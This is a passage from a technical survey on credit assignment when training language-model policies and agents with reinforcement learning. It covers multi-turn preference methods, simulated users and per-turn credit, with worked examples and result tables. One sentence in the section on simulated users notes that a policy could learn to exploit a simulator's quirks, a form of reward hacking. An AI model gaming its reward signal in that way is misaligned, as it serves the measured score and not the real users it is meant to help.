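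When each token of a text is an action, the state is everything written so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. Jia and colleagues note that C then becomes, in effect, a ratio between the probabilities of entire responses. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to choose each of 100 tokens, the ratio is about 10³⁰. With a KL penalty, the optimal policy's ratio stays within the exp(1/β) limit from the analysis of greedy sampling, but that limit is very loose when β is small. The reassuring version of the theorem therefore suits robots, which can reach the same position by many paths, better than it suits language models.

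*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, a follow-up by Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), lets the learner choose its own episodes. If a single data distribution could cover every candidate policy reasonably well, learning from outcome rewards again requires only about H times as much data as learning from step rewards. The same holds for preferences between whole episodes under the Bradley-Terry model.

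Without that condition, the gap can be enormous even over a short horizon. Chen and colleagues construct a family of two-step problems where the reward depends on d unknown numbers. A learner that sees a reward for each step needs roughly d²/ε² episodes to come within ε of the best policy. One that sees only the total needs a number of episodes exponential in d. The difficulty arises because the total loses information about each reward, and shortening the episode would not remove it.

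Their algorithm estimates the rewards and the long-term values together. They warn that a learner can get stuck if it first fits a reward model to the totals and only then uses that model to decide where to explore. It keeps exploring places where the new data never contradict the model's errors, and in the worst case no number of episodes is enough. Ordinary RLHF also fits its reward model first, and usually collects few fresh comparisons from the resulting policy.

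## Preferences between replies and between whole conversations

In a conversation, the value of a response can depend on what the user writes next and how the policy replies. Someone who judges the response alone has to guess both. If the score doesn't account for what the response leads to, dividing it among the parts of the response doesn't help.

### When a question beats a guess

Suppose a user asks, "How many people live in Portland?" 60% of users who ask this mean the city in Oregon, and the rest mean the one in Maine. The policy can guess Oregon or ask which city the user means. Labellers who see only the clarifying question rate it poorly because it doesn't contain an answer yet. But after the user replies and the policy answers, 90% of users are satisfied.

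| First response | Average rating on its own | Users satisfied in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Guess Oregon | 0.6 | 60% |
| Ask which city | 0.3 | 90% |

Labels on single responses train the policy to guess. Suppose labellers instead compare two finished conversations, one in which the policy guesses and one in which it asks a question first. They prefer the conversation that satisfied its user, and choose at random if both did or neither did. If asking satisfies the user 90% of the time and guessing 60%, the conversation with the question wins ½ + (0.9 − 0.6)/2 = 65% of the time, so these labels train the policy to ask.

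Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that ordinary preference labels have this effect on real models. A labeller who has Oregon in mind sees a complete answer in one reply and only a question in the other. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, add that a rater can hardly tell which response is better without seeing how the user reacts and how the chatbot then changes its answer. They also give the example of a seller whose opening price looks too high but gets the seller a better deal.

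The 90% depends on how well the policy uses the user's answer. If the policy often ignores the answer and satisfies only half of these users, asking does worse than guessing even when labellers see the whole conversation. The Q-value, Q^π(s, y), includes this dependence because it is the expected final score when y is the response to conversation s and policy π writes all later responses. For the question, it is 0.9 under a policy that uses answers well and 0.5 under one that often ignores them.

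Training can get stuck with a policy that rarely asks questions. Suppose the policy asks 5% of the time and uses the answers badly. Its average score is 0.595, so asking has an advantage of −0.095, and the update makes questions rarer. The policy then gets even less practice using answers, although a policy that asked and used the answers well would satisfy 90% of users.

One solution is to first teach the skill needed later in the conversation. Zhang and colleagues use a separate model, already fine-tuned on examples, to write every answer that follows a clarifying question. In *UserRL*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3 models with simulated users on tasks such as booking a trip or uncovering the hidden twist in a story. Models that first learned from example conversations kept improving during reinforcement learning, while those that didn't levelled off early. In some tasks,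 this preparation more than doubled the final score.

### Conversations the policy would not have had

A common shortcut is to take a logged conversation, treat everything before the last response as a fixed prompt, and train the policy on the last response only. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Regressing the Relative Future* that another model wrote the earlier responses. The policy therefore learns to finish conversations that the other model began, but in use it has to continue its own. Statisticians call this kind of mismatch between training and use covariate shift.

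If the model in the logs always guessed what the user meant, no logged conversation contains a clarifying question or a user's answer to one. A policy trained on these logs that later starts asking questions has not been trained to respond to the answers. Similarly, if the policy makes an error in its second response that the logged model never made, the logs contain no examples of how to recover from it.

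Covariate shift and short-sighted labels are separate problems, and a method can fix one without fixing the other. Sampling the last response from the current policy doesn't remove the covariate shift, because the policy still didn't generate the earlier turns. The shift also remains if a developer scores the final outcome of every conversation but starts each one from a logged history. If the policy generates its own histories but training counts only the last response, the labels are still short-sighted.

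### Comparing two full conversations

Shani and colleagues' multi-turn preference optimization (MTPO) addresses both faults. The current policy holds two complete conversations from the same starting prompt, and the only feedback is which one is better. In the worked example, the policy would sometimes ask and sometimes guess, and the comparison would come after the user had received an answer.

The method treats training as a game, as the Nash methods for single responses do, and looks for a policy that no other policy can beat. It therefore needs a Q-value based on preferences. With β as the weight of the KL penalty and π₀ as the reference policy, this is

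Q(x, y) = E[ P(the finished conversation beats one by π′) − β × (sum of KL(π ‖ π₀) over the remaining turns) ]

Here x is the conversation so far, y is the next response, π finishes the conversation, and π′ is the opponent. The opponent's conversation starts from the beginning, not from x. A response thus gets credit for leading to a better conversation than the opponent's, even if the opponent's never passes through x.

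If the opponent always guesses and we leave out the KL penalty, the Q-value is 0.65 for asking and 0.5 for guessing. In self-play, the opponent is the current policy. Once that policy asks half the time, it satisfies 75% of users, and the values fall to 0.575 and 0.425 because the opponent is stronger. The gap between them stays at 0.15.

Each round then updates the policy at every point in the conversation:

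πₜ₊₁(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(βη) × πₜ(y | x)^(1 − βη) × exp( η Q(x, y) )

The step size is η. The last factor favours responses that lead to winning conversations, and the first pulls the policy back towards the reference policy. Shani and colleagues prove that the policy converges to the unique equilibrium of the KL-regularized game, and that its KL divergence from the equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The proof assumes exact Q-values for every response, which avoids the exploration problem.

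The version for language models replaces the exact update with a policy gradient. A preference model, trained in advance, compares the two conversations, and a value function predicts the result once per turn. All tokens in a response share one advantage. A variant called MTPO-τ samples the conversations from a mixture of the current and reference policies. It did better than plain MTPO, possibly because the mixture is more random and so produces fewer pairs of nearly identical conversations, which give the preference model little to compare.

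The main test was Education Dialogue, in which a teacher explains a topic to a student who learns best in a particular way, such as by discussion or hands-on work. The teacher doesn't know this beforehand, so finding out early can improve the rest of the conversation. T5 models with 770 million or 3 billion parameters played both roles. Google's Gemini Ultra wrote the original conversations, supplied the preferences and judged the results, so no people were involved. The single-turn baseline learned from Gemini's comparisons of two possible next responses, made with instructions to consider their effect on the whole conversation. The table gives the average preference for the first-named method across 1,000 conversations.

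| Comparison | 770M model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-turn RLHF against single-turn RLHF | 55% | 82% |
| MTPO-τ against single-turn RLHF | 72% | 93–95% |
| MTPO-τ against multi-turn RLHF | 71% | 86% |

(The range reflects two slightly inconsistent entries for one pair in the published table.) Multi-turn RLHF also uses whole conversations, but it fits an ordinary reward model to the comparisons. In the small model, moving from single responses to conversations helped little, and most of MTPO-τ's advantage came from replacing the reward model with self-play. In the larger model, both changes mattered.

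Another baseline finished the conversation after each of two candidate responses and labeled the responses based on the outcomes. With a smaller model as judge, this was no better than judging the responses directly, and multi-turn RLHF beat it 59% to 41%. Shani and colleagues suggest that such labels go out of date as the policy changes. The clarifying question has the same problem, because its value rises from 0.5 to 0.9 as the policy learns to use the answer.

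In a second environment, Car Dealer, the policy's task was to sell a car at a high price. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the price reached an average of 58.4, and MTPO reached 57.1 from comparisons alone. With a fixed set of comparisons as training data, RLHF with a reward model reached 53.2 and MTPO reached 58.6. The experiment had no single-turn baseline, so it tests whether comparisons can replace an explicit score but not whether a longer horizon helps.

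### Regression on the rest of the conversation

REFUEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, keeps an ordinary reward model but applies it to finished conversations. It also avoids the separate value function, which takes a lot of memory. Each training example takes four steps:

1. The current policy talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn.
2. It writes two different responses, y and y′, to the same message.
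3. It continues both conversations to the end, and the reward model scores them R and R′.
4. Training adjusts the policy π to bring the left side of this equation close to the right:

(1/η) [ log( π(y | s) / πₜ(y | s) ) − log( π(y′ | s) / πₜ(y′ | s) ) ] = R − R′

The equation comes from the same algebra as DPO, with the Q-value in place of the reward and the current policy πₜ in place of the reference policy. Q is not directly observable, but the final score can replace it as the target in least-squares regression, because the regression fits averages and the final score equals Q on average.

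In the Portland example, a satisfied user counts as 1 and a dissatisfied one as 0. When y is the question and y′ is the guess, R − R′ is +1 in 36% of pairs, −1 in 6% and 0 in the rest. The average is 0.3, which equals the difference in Q-values. With η = 1, one round of perfect regression would multiply the odds of asking rather than guessing by e^0.3, or about 1.35.

To test REFUEL, Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct in conversations of up to five turns, with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct simulating the user. GPT-4 compared conversations after training with the original model's conversations on 500 test prompts. REFUEL uses the same update as REBEL, an earlier single-turn method, so runs with REBEL can separate the effects of the two faults. The table gives win rates in percent, with REFUEL in the last row.

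| Earlier turns written by | Responses trained | Turn 1 | Turn 5 | Average of five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model in the logs | Last only | 60.0 | 48.4 | 51.5 |
| Current policy | Last only | 55.2 | 57.8 | 54.2 |
| Model in the logs | Any turn, scored at the end | 58.3 | 54.6 | 54.2 |
| Current policy | Any turn, scored at the end | 55.2 | 58.6 | 56.6 |

Fixing either fault alone raised the average by about 2.7 points, and fixing both raised it by about five. The first row is also consistent with covariate shift, since the policy does best on the opening turn, where no earlier turns can differ from those in training, and falls below the untrained model by the end. With 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the pattern across turns is better evidence than any one entry.

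The same caution applies to the best-known claim from this work, that the 8-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion-parameter one in long conversations. REFUEL scored 57.2% against the larger model's 53.0% at the fourth turn, and 58.6% against 55.4% at the fifth. The larger model was well ahead in the first two turns and had a higher average, 61.2%.

A second experiment took the user's messages in a fixed order from two existing datasets, one of which had messages written by people. On that dataset, REFUEL won 82.8% of comparisons, against 80.2% for the best alternative. On the other, it won 79.6% against 73.4%. But REBEL with logged histories won only 34.4% on the other dataset when it trained on every turn, compared with 70.4% when it trained only the last response. Scoring the end of the conversation therefore does not always help if the histories are still logged. The experiment also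 could not reward clarifying questions, because the user's next message was the same whatever the policy wrote.

REFUEL still explores passively, so a policy that almost never asks questions would hardly learn to ask them. Its guarantee applies only to policies whose conversations and responses the training data already cover. Gao and colleagues note that policy-gradient methods "cannot do strategic exploration".

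### Changing the label and keeping the training

MTPO and REFUEL need their own training code. Other methods keep ordinary single-response training but replace the label with an estimate of the response's Q-value.

Zhang and colleagues looked one exchange ahead. They used factual questions to which several human annotators had given different correct answers, and treated each answer as the one a particular user wanted. When the policy proposed a clarifying question, each simulated user replied according to the answer they wanted, and the separate model then answered. The preferred first response was the one that led to the right answer for the most users. Ties went to the direct answer, which discourages needless questions. If five users sent the Portland message and three meant Oregon, guessing Oregon would score 3/5, while a well-handled clarifying question could score up to 5/5.

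They tested three base models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 1,960 questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. These labels improved F1 by 4 to 5% compared with ordinary preference labels. F1 falls when the policy misses an expected answer or gives a wrong one. The method was also 3% more accurate in deciding whether to ask at all.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, simulate more of the future and apply the idea to longer tasks. After each response, a language model plays the user for up to a fixed number of further turns, called the window, and the reward is the average score of the resulting conversations. That score has three parts:

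score = success at the task − penalty for length + a model's rating of interactivity

Llama-3.1-8B was trained to help users, simulated by GPT-4o-mini, write documents, fix code and solve maths problems. In the table, BLEU measures how closely the finished document matches a target article, and the interactivity scores are also for the document task.

| Version | Documents (BLEU) | Code that passes tests | Maths accuracy | Interactivity |
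|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 32.2 | 9.3% | 11.0% | 46 |
| Prompted to ask questions | 35.0 | 11.0% | 12.5% | 62 |
| Trained with PPO | 38.5 | 14.0% | 13.0% | 78 |
| Trained with online DPO | 36.8 | 13.0% | 16.5% | 92 |

The headline gain of 18.5% in task performance is an average of relative improvements over the prompted model. The absolute gains are between 2 and 4 points. Interactivity improved more, but that gain is less informative because training directly rewarded a model's rating of interactivity. The most useful comparison varies the window on the document task. With a window of zero, the reward has the same three parts but covers only the immediate response. Windows of one to three turns did better on document quality, length and interactivity, and longer windows generally helped more.

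Simulated turns are expensive, and a company with a working product already has real ones. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Policy Optimization*, propose a method (IterPO) that learns from these logs:

1. Deploy the policy and record complete conversations with their outcomes, such as a purchase or a solved problem.
2. Label each response with the outcome of its conversation, discounted by the number of turns that followed, and fit a model to predict this number. The result is an estimate of Q.
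3. Run ordinary GRPO with this model as the reward model, then deploy the new policy and repeat.

The method rests on a classical result about policy improvement. Suppose that after every possible history, the new policy's responses have at least as high an expected Q-value as the old policy's. Then using the new policy for the first response and the old one afterwards cannot lower the expected outcome. Using the new policy for the second response as well cannot lower it either, and the same holds for each later response. The new policy is therefore at least as good over whole conversations, even though it was trained on one response at a time.

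Collecting new logs in each round also limits covariate shift, because the histories come from the policy's last version. But the Q-estimates are reliable only for responses similar to those in the logs. If the deployed policy nearly always writes the same thing, the model has little data for estimating the value of anything else. Jiang and colleagues suggest prompting the deployed policy to vary its tone or length. This would require a correction in step 2, because the logged responses would no longer come from the policy whose value the model estimates.

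IterPO was tested on six negotiation games in which Qwen2.5-7B played both sides. There were four rounds of 400 conversations each. The scores are average outcomes on new scenarios, discounted by 10% per turn. Single-turn GRPO treated each response as a separate decision, without considering later turns.

| Game | Starting policy | Single-turn GRPO | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
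| Splitting a sum of money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Dividing books, hats and balls | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Agreeing on a job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Planning a joint project | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

IterPO had the highest score of any method in five of the six games. The exception was the camping game, where a method that simply learned which conversations had ended in agreement reached 0.54. The longer horizon helped most in games with several items or issues, where a negotiator benefits from learning what the other side wants. It made almost no difference in the sale, where price was the only issue. In several games, the trained policies started asking about the other side's priorities, although they were not directly rewarded for asking questions. Part of each gain came from faster agreement, which the discount rewards, but the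 deals themselves also improved in all six games.

### Dividing a conversation's score among its turns

*Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ITPO, a method that derives a score for each turn from the final score of the conversation. ITPO trains a second language model, π_φ, alongside the policy. As in DPO, each token has an implicit reward of β log(π_φ / π_ref), where π_ref is a fixed reference model. Training adjusts π_φ until the sum of these rewards over a whole conversation predicts its final score. The score for a turn is the sum of the rewards for the tokens in that response.

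Adding up the token rewards in each response removes much of the noise. In one maths tutoring conversation, the rewards for words such as "with" and "please" kept changing throughout training. But from the 20th update on, the highest total was consistently for the first response, where the tutor cleared up an ambiguity in the student's request.

A normalized version, Norm-ITPO, turns the scores into shares of the actual outcome:

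reward for turn k = outcome × exp(score of turn k / η) / (sum of the same exponential over all turns)

Here η controls how unequal the shares are. If a conversation has an outcome of 0.8, its three turns score 1, 0 and 0, and η is 1, the turns receive rewards of 0.46, 0.17 and 0.17. This keeps rewards on a stable scale, but no share can be negative, so a harmful turn in a successful conversation still gets a positive reward. Only comparison with other conversations can make that turn's advantage negative.

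The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with a larger Qwen model simulating the user. With RLOO, maths accuracy was 29.1% when every turn received the full outcome reward, 30.0% when the reward was divided among turns at random, and 32.5% with Norm-ITPO. The reported 34% improvement in maths is in a score that also penalizes length, and more than half of it came from shorter output. In the other two tasks, document writing improved by 7.5 BLEU points and medical advice by 4.1 points on a 100-point scale.

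To check whether the turn scores made sense, three human experts picked the best and worst turn in each of 32 conversations. Norm-ITPO's scores matched 48 of these 64 choices, compared with 58 for Gemini 3.0 Pro and about 16 expected from random picks.

Qian and colleagues found less benefit from treating turns differently. They tried several fixed rules, such as giving more credit to turns shortly before a success, but none beat equal credit for every turn on average across their eight environments. How they scored the whole conversation mattered more. With equal credit for every turn, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged 0.565 when earlier successes counted for more and 0.508 when all successes counted equally. The two findings are compatible because ITPO learns from outcomes which turns matter, whereas a fixed rule does not distinguish a useful question from an irrelevant one.

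### Long transcripts and simulated users

Comparing whole conversations takes more time per label than comparing single responses. Suppose a conversation has ten turns, each with a 30-word message from the user and a 200-word response. An annotator comparing two such conversations reads 4,600 words, which takes about 20 minutes and yields at most one bit of information about 20 responses. Comparing two single responses takes a couple of minutes. The label for a whole conversation is also a noisier measure of each turn's effect. Under the 1/√T model, if ten turns contribute equally and independently to the outcome, detecting the effect of each one takes about 90 conversations, ten times as many as for a single turn.

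Jiang and colleagues say that pairwise preferences over long conversations are often impractical to collect. None of the experiments in this section collected them from people. Language models, existing reward models or automatic checks supplied the scores, and in nearly every case a language model played the user during training.

A simulated user can make a method look better than it is. In the Portland example, the simulated user always answers the question, but a real one might give up. If only two-thirds of users answer and the rest leave unsatisfied, asking satisfies 0.9 × ⅔ = 60% of users, the same as guessing. If even fewer answer, guessing is better, and a policy trained on the simulated user would ask too often. The policy could also learn to exploit the simulator's quirks, a form of reward hacking that a later section discusses. Learning from deployed conversations, as IterPO proposes,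 would avoid this problem, but in its published tests a model played both the user and the assistant.

In the largest test with real people, Wu and colleagues had 201 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers write documents with an anonymous assistant. CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4% compared with assistants trained without simulated futures. Workers said the other assistants passively agreed with them, while CollabLLM asked useful questions. This is good evidence that training on simulated users can carry over to real ones, at least for writing. It doesn't isolate the effect of the longer horizon, because CollabLLM's reward also favoured interactivity and brevity.

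Qian and colleagues replaced the simulated user with people in two of their guessing games, again only for evaluation. In the game where the model guesses what the user has in mind, the 8-billion-parameter model succeeded 56% of the time with GPT-4o as the user and 78% of the time with people. The smaller model's success rate rose from 61% to 78%. GPT-4o had mostly answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as cooperative and volunteered hints. Simulated users can therefore also be less helpful than real ones, and a policy trained only with them has little chance to learn to use such hints.

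## Assigning credit across the actions of a long task

An agent that repairs software or processes a refund calls the language model many times and usually gets one score at the end, for whether the task succeeded. At each turn, the policy writes a response that contains a command, a tool runs it, and the tool's output joins the text that the policy reads next. The policy does not control that output. A web page may have changed since the last visit, a request may time out, and a database query reveals only a few of the database's rows. Zhang cites one set-up for SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per episode.

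### One wrong call in ten turns

Suppose an agent takes ten turns to refund a duplicate payment, and at turn 3 it looks up the wrong order number. The other nine actions are sound, including checking the refund policy, calculating the amount and writing a polite message, but the money goes to the wrong customer and the episode scores 0. If half the attempts in the group succeed, the baseline is 0.5, and all ten turns get an advantage of −0.5 (before GRPO divides by the standard deviation). The update therefore discourages the refund policy check as strongly as the wrong lookup.

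Other episodes correct this on average, as they do for the tokens of a single response. Suppose the policy looks up the wrong order half the time. It notices the mistake and succeeds in 20% of those episodes, compared with 80% of the episodes where it looks up the right order.

| Action | Success when it occurs | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the refund policy at turn 1 (every episode) | 50% | 0 |
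| Looks up the right order at turn 3 | 80% | +0.3 |
| Looks up the wrong order at turn 3 | 20% | −0.3 |
| Takes a sound step after the wrong lookup | 20% | −0.3 |

The sound step in the last row averages −0.3, but so does every alternative at that point that doesn't change the outcome. Pushing them all down equally has no effect, because their probabilities must add up to one. The penalties cancel out only if training samples the alternatives. If all four failures in a group of eight continue with the same sound step, the update makes that step less likely.

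Large mistakes take few episodes to detect. By the three-standard-error test used for the 1/√T model, about 16 episodes are enough to detect the gap between 80% and 20% success. If the wrong lookup lowered success only from 80% to 70%, detecting the difference would take about 670 episodes. At 131,000 tokens each, that is nearly 90 million tokens to learn about one choice, although the same episodes also provide evidence about the others.

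### What would identify an action's contribution

Zhang describes an experiment that would settle how much an action contributed. Return everything to its condition just before turn 3, the database as well as the conversation. Run one branch with the action that the agent took and another with a different action. Let the same policy finish both branches, score them by the same rule, and repeat. The average of

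R(branch with the action taken) − R(branch with the alternative)

is then an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. In the refund example, the wrong lookup has an effect of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 if the alternative is the right lookup. If the policy draws the alternative itself, it repeats the mistake half the time, and the effect is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, which is the advantage. A different policy for finishing the task, or a different scoring rule, would change the number again. A claim about an action's credit is therefore incomplete without these choices.

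VinePPO runs a similar experiment on mathematics problems, where continuing from the same text is usually close enough to restoring the state. For an agent, pasting an old transcript into the prompt does not restore a deleted file or an expired login. The number of extra turns also grows with roughly the square of the episode's length. Nine continuations from each point between turns would add 405 turns to a ten-turn episode and 11,025 to a 50-turn one.

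A developer who cannot restore the state can compare logged episodes in which the agent reached the same state and then took different actions. Each action has to appear in the logs, and among episodes in the same state, the choice of action must be unrelated to anything else that affects the outcome. If the second condition fails, the logs may not even show whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an abstract example, which a log of router repairs can illustrate.

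Every entry in the log has the same text up to a choice between two tools, Patch and Reset. Each tool appears in half the entries, and every repair succeeds. The log leaves out the age of the router, but the technician could see it and always used Patch on new routers and Reset on old ones. Two different worlds would produce this log:

| | New router (Patch used, worked) | Old router (Reset used, worked) | Average effect of Patch over Reset |
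|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | Reset would have failed | Patch would also have worked | +½ |
| World 2 | Reset would also have worked | Patch would have failed | −½ |

No method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can tell these worlds apart, however many entries it reads.

The example depends on the technician knowing something the log omits. When a language model samples its action from a fully recorded prompt, no unrecorded information affects the choice, so comparing the outcomes of its actions after the same prompt is still sound. The risk of a misleading comparison is greater when the logs come from people or other systems, when records are incomplete, or when the method treats different histories as the same state.

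Zhang ranks evidence about credit in four tiers: restored branches, logged comparisons that meet the two conditions, counterfactuals generated by a model, and predictions or other proxies. Most practical methods rely on the lower tiers because restoring branches takes so many resources, though even a proxy can improve training.

### A critic for whole turns

A critic is another name for a value function. Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, trained critics that make one forecast per turn instead of one per token. One critic estimates Q(s, a), the Q-value of response a in situation s, and the other estimates V(s), the value of the situation before the policy responds. Training moves them towards these targets:

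Q(s, a) → r + γ V(s′)

V(s) → average of Q(s, a) over responses that the current policy would write

Here r is any reward earned at that turn, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount. The turn's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s), and every token in the response gets that value. With accurate critics, the wrong lookup gets 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 in a single episode, and a sound step that follows it gets about zero.

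Because each target covers only one turn, ArCHer's critics can learn from episodes that earlier versions of the policy produced. PPO discards such episodes after each round. Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on Twenty Questions, where a GPT-2 policy had to identify one of 157 words and lost a point for every turn without the answer. PPO needed more than 100,000 episodes to reach an average score just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000.

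This hundredfold reduction in data comes from reusing data as well as from better credit assignment, and the experiment does not separate their effects. In a similar game about cities, training became unstable when the critics could use only the latest 48 episodes. ArCHer also did better than the other methods on three harder tasks and tied with the best of them on a detective game. Replacing GPT-2 with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model made ArCHer learn faster on a ten-word version of Twenty Questions.

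Later comparisons gave conflicting results on whether critics help agents. Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5 models on TextWorld, a text adventure game. Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used the same models on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an egg and putting it on a table. In both studies, PPO used an ordinary critic that made a forecast for each token. The table gives success rates in percent.

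| Task and model size | PPO | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextWorld, four-step quests, 1.5B | 88 | 51 | 18 |
| TextWorld, eight-step quests, 1.5B | 59 | 0 | 2 |
| TextWorld, eight-step quests, 7B | 72 | 47 | 36 |
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 54 | 70 | 73 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 80 | 76 | 78 |

On TextWorld, agents barely learned without the critic. On ALFWorld, the critic hurt the small model and slightly helped the large one. The two studies also used different training code and settings, so the tasks may not explain the different results.

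### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Feng and colleagues avoid a critic by looking for natural experiments in the data. Their method, GiGPO, runs eight attempts at a task from the same starting point and finds the moments when the agent faced an identical state, such as the same page of search results. It then compares what the agent did there:

advantage = (advantage of the whole attempt) + ω × (advantage among actions taken from the same state)

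They set the weight ω to 1. An action's return is the discounted later reward. In their example from WebShop, a simulated online shop, one attempt opens the wrong item, goes back, opens the right item and buys it. Another attempt moves on to the next page and never finds the item. With a discount of 0.9, the three actions taken on the results page compare like this:

| Action on the results page | What followed | Return | Return minus average |
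|---|---|---|---|
| Open the right item | Purchase | 0.90 | +0.36 |
| Open the wrong item | Back, right item, purchase | 0.73 | +0.19 |
| Go to the next page | Failure | 0 | −0.54 |

The credits are in the right order, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it. Pushing its credit below zero would take more attempts, including some with a better outcome from that page.

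In the refund example, GiGPO would compare right and wrong lookups directly if the attempts reached turn 3 in the same state. It would also compare a sound step after the wrong lookup only with other steps taken from the same state, which would remove most of the unfair blame. The whole-attempt term would still penalize every turn.

GiGPO clearly beat GRPO over three training runs per setting. The table gives success rates in percent for the version that does not divide by the standard deviation.

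| Task and model size | GRPO | GiGPO |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.1 |
| ALFWorld, 7B | 77.6 | 90.2 |
| WebShop, 1.5B | 56.8 | 67.4 |
| WebShop, 7B | 66.1 | 75.2 |

The extra calculations took about half a second in a training round of six minutes. Removing either term from the advantage lowered success substantially.

GiGPO relies on states that recur. Throughout training in ALFWorld, more than 65% of states recurred, at first partly because the agent got stuck in loops. If no state recurs, GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO, which Feng and colleagues describe as a lower bound on its performance.

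Results on open-ended search cast doubt on that bound. In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions that require several searches. On BrowseComp-Plus, which uses a fixed collection of documents, GiGPO scored higher than GRPO with a 32-billion-parameter model (38.2% to 33.3%) but lower with an 8-billion-parameter one (26.1% to 27.7%). On GAIA, a set of research questions, a small Gemma model scored 34.3% with GRPO and 13.3% with GiGPO. If GiGPO had found no matching states, it would have scored about the same as GRPO, so the matches it found may have produced misleading credit. On BrowseComp-Plus, GiGPO's agents also stopped searching sooner than GRPO's.

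Yin and colleagues match similar actions instead of identical states. When the agent's context fills up, it writes a summary that cites the earlier turns with the most important evidence. Two searches count as a match if they return largely the same documents. Training then adjusts the advantage of each cited turn:

- In a successful attempt, the turn gets extra credit, and more still if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a match.
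- If both successful and failed attempts cite a match, the turn gets no extra credit.
- In a failed attempt, the turn gets an extra penalty if at least two failures and no successes cite a match.

This method raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus to 40.6% with the 8-billion-parameter model and 47.0% with the larger one, compared with 32.1% and 41.4% for the best alternative. Without the extra penalty for repeated failures, accuracy fell to 26.5% and 34.9%. The test had only 83 questions, so each one is worth more than a percentage point, but the team repeated the main runs with three seeds. The method still measures association, so a search that every successful attempt includes would earn extra credit even if it contributed nothing.

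### Working backwards from the outcome

Hindsight credit assignment asks how much more common an action is among successful episodes than the policy's own probabilities would suggest. Bayes' rule links that to the action's value:

P(a | s, success) / π(a | s) = P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

In the refund example, 80% of successful episodes contain the right lookup, but the policy chooses it 50% of the time. Dividing 80% by 50% gives 1.6, and multiplying that by the overall success rate of 50% gives 80%, the correct value for the lookup.

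The hard part is estimating the probability of an action given the outcome. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the original method trains a separate model for this, while a newer one, HCAPO, uses the policy itself. HCAPO shows the policy how the episode ended and measures the probability it then assigns to the action it took. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), which introduced HCAPO, acknowledges that small models may give imprecise estimates and that prompts containing the outcome differ from the model's usual prompts.

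Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, point out that HCAPO in practice leaves out the denominator, π(a | s). It compares each action's hindsight score with the average over the episode, so closing a pop-up window can score highly just because the agent would have closed it anyway. RELACE scores the same action with and without the outcome in the prompt and takes the ratio:

weight = (probability with the outcome shown) / (probability without it)

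Both probabilities are averages per token, so long actions are not at a disadvantage. RELACE divides each weight by the episode's average, limits extreme values, and multiplies the action's discounted return by the result. It then compares the weighted returns of actions taken from the same state, as GiGPO does, and adds the advantage of the whole attempt.

With Qwen2.5-1.5B, RELACE succeeded in 96.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 79.4% of WebShop tasks. Those rates were 5.5 and 5.6 percentage points above published GiGPO results, and 9.4 and 10.9 points above HCAPO's.

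Chakrabarti and Indurthi describe the weights as measures of relevance, not of causal contribution. The model's rating of how well an action fits a successful outcome may not match how often that action leads to one. The weights also have no effect in a failed episode with a score of 0, because they multiply that score. In the ten-turn failure, the hindsight score would therefore not help, and RELACE could single out turn 3 only by comparing it with more successful attempts from the same state.

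Counterfactual methods use a model to predict the missing branch. C3, one of the methods in Zhang's survey, replaces a turn with a default action and has a language model estimate the score the episode would then have received. The turn's credit is the actual score minus that estimate. This could identify the wrong lookup in a single failed episode, without rerunning any tools. But the estimate's accuracy depends on how well the model knows how the tools and the customer would have reacted, and the estimate changes with the default action. Zhang therefore recommends checking such estimates against restored branches wherever possible.

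### Mixing credit for the episode and the step

The advantage of a whole attempt is noisy about single actions, while a comparison within a small group of matching states can be wrong because the group is small. GiGPO adds the two in fixed proportions. GACA, the method in *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), changes the proportions at each step:

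A = (1 − λ) × (episode advantage) + λ × (step advantage), with λ = min(0.5 + 0.25c, 1)

Here c measures how improbable the response was under the policy that generated it. It is the average negative log-probability of the response's tokens, divided by the average for all responses in the episode. An average response has c = 1, and 75% of its advantage comes from the comparison with other actions. At c = 2, all of it does. The reasoning is that there are few real alternatives to compare when the policy strongly favors one action, whereas the choice may matter more when the probability is spread across several. However, c is an imperfect guide because unusual wording can also make a response improbable.

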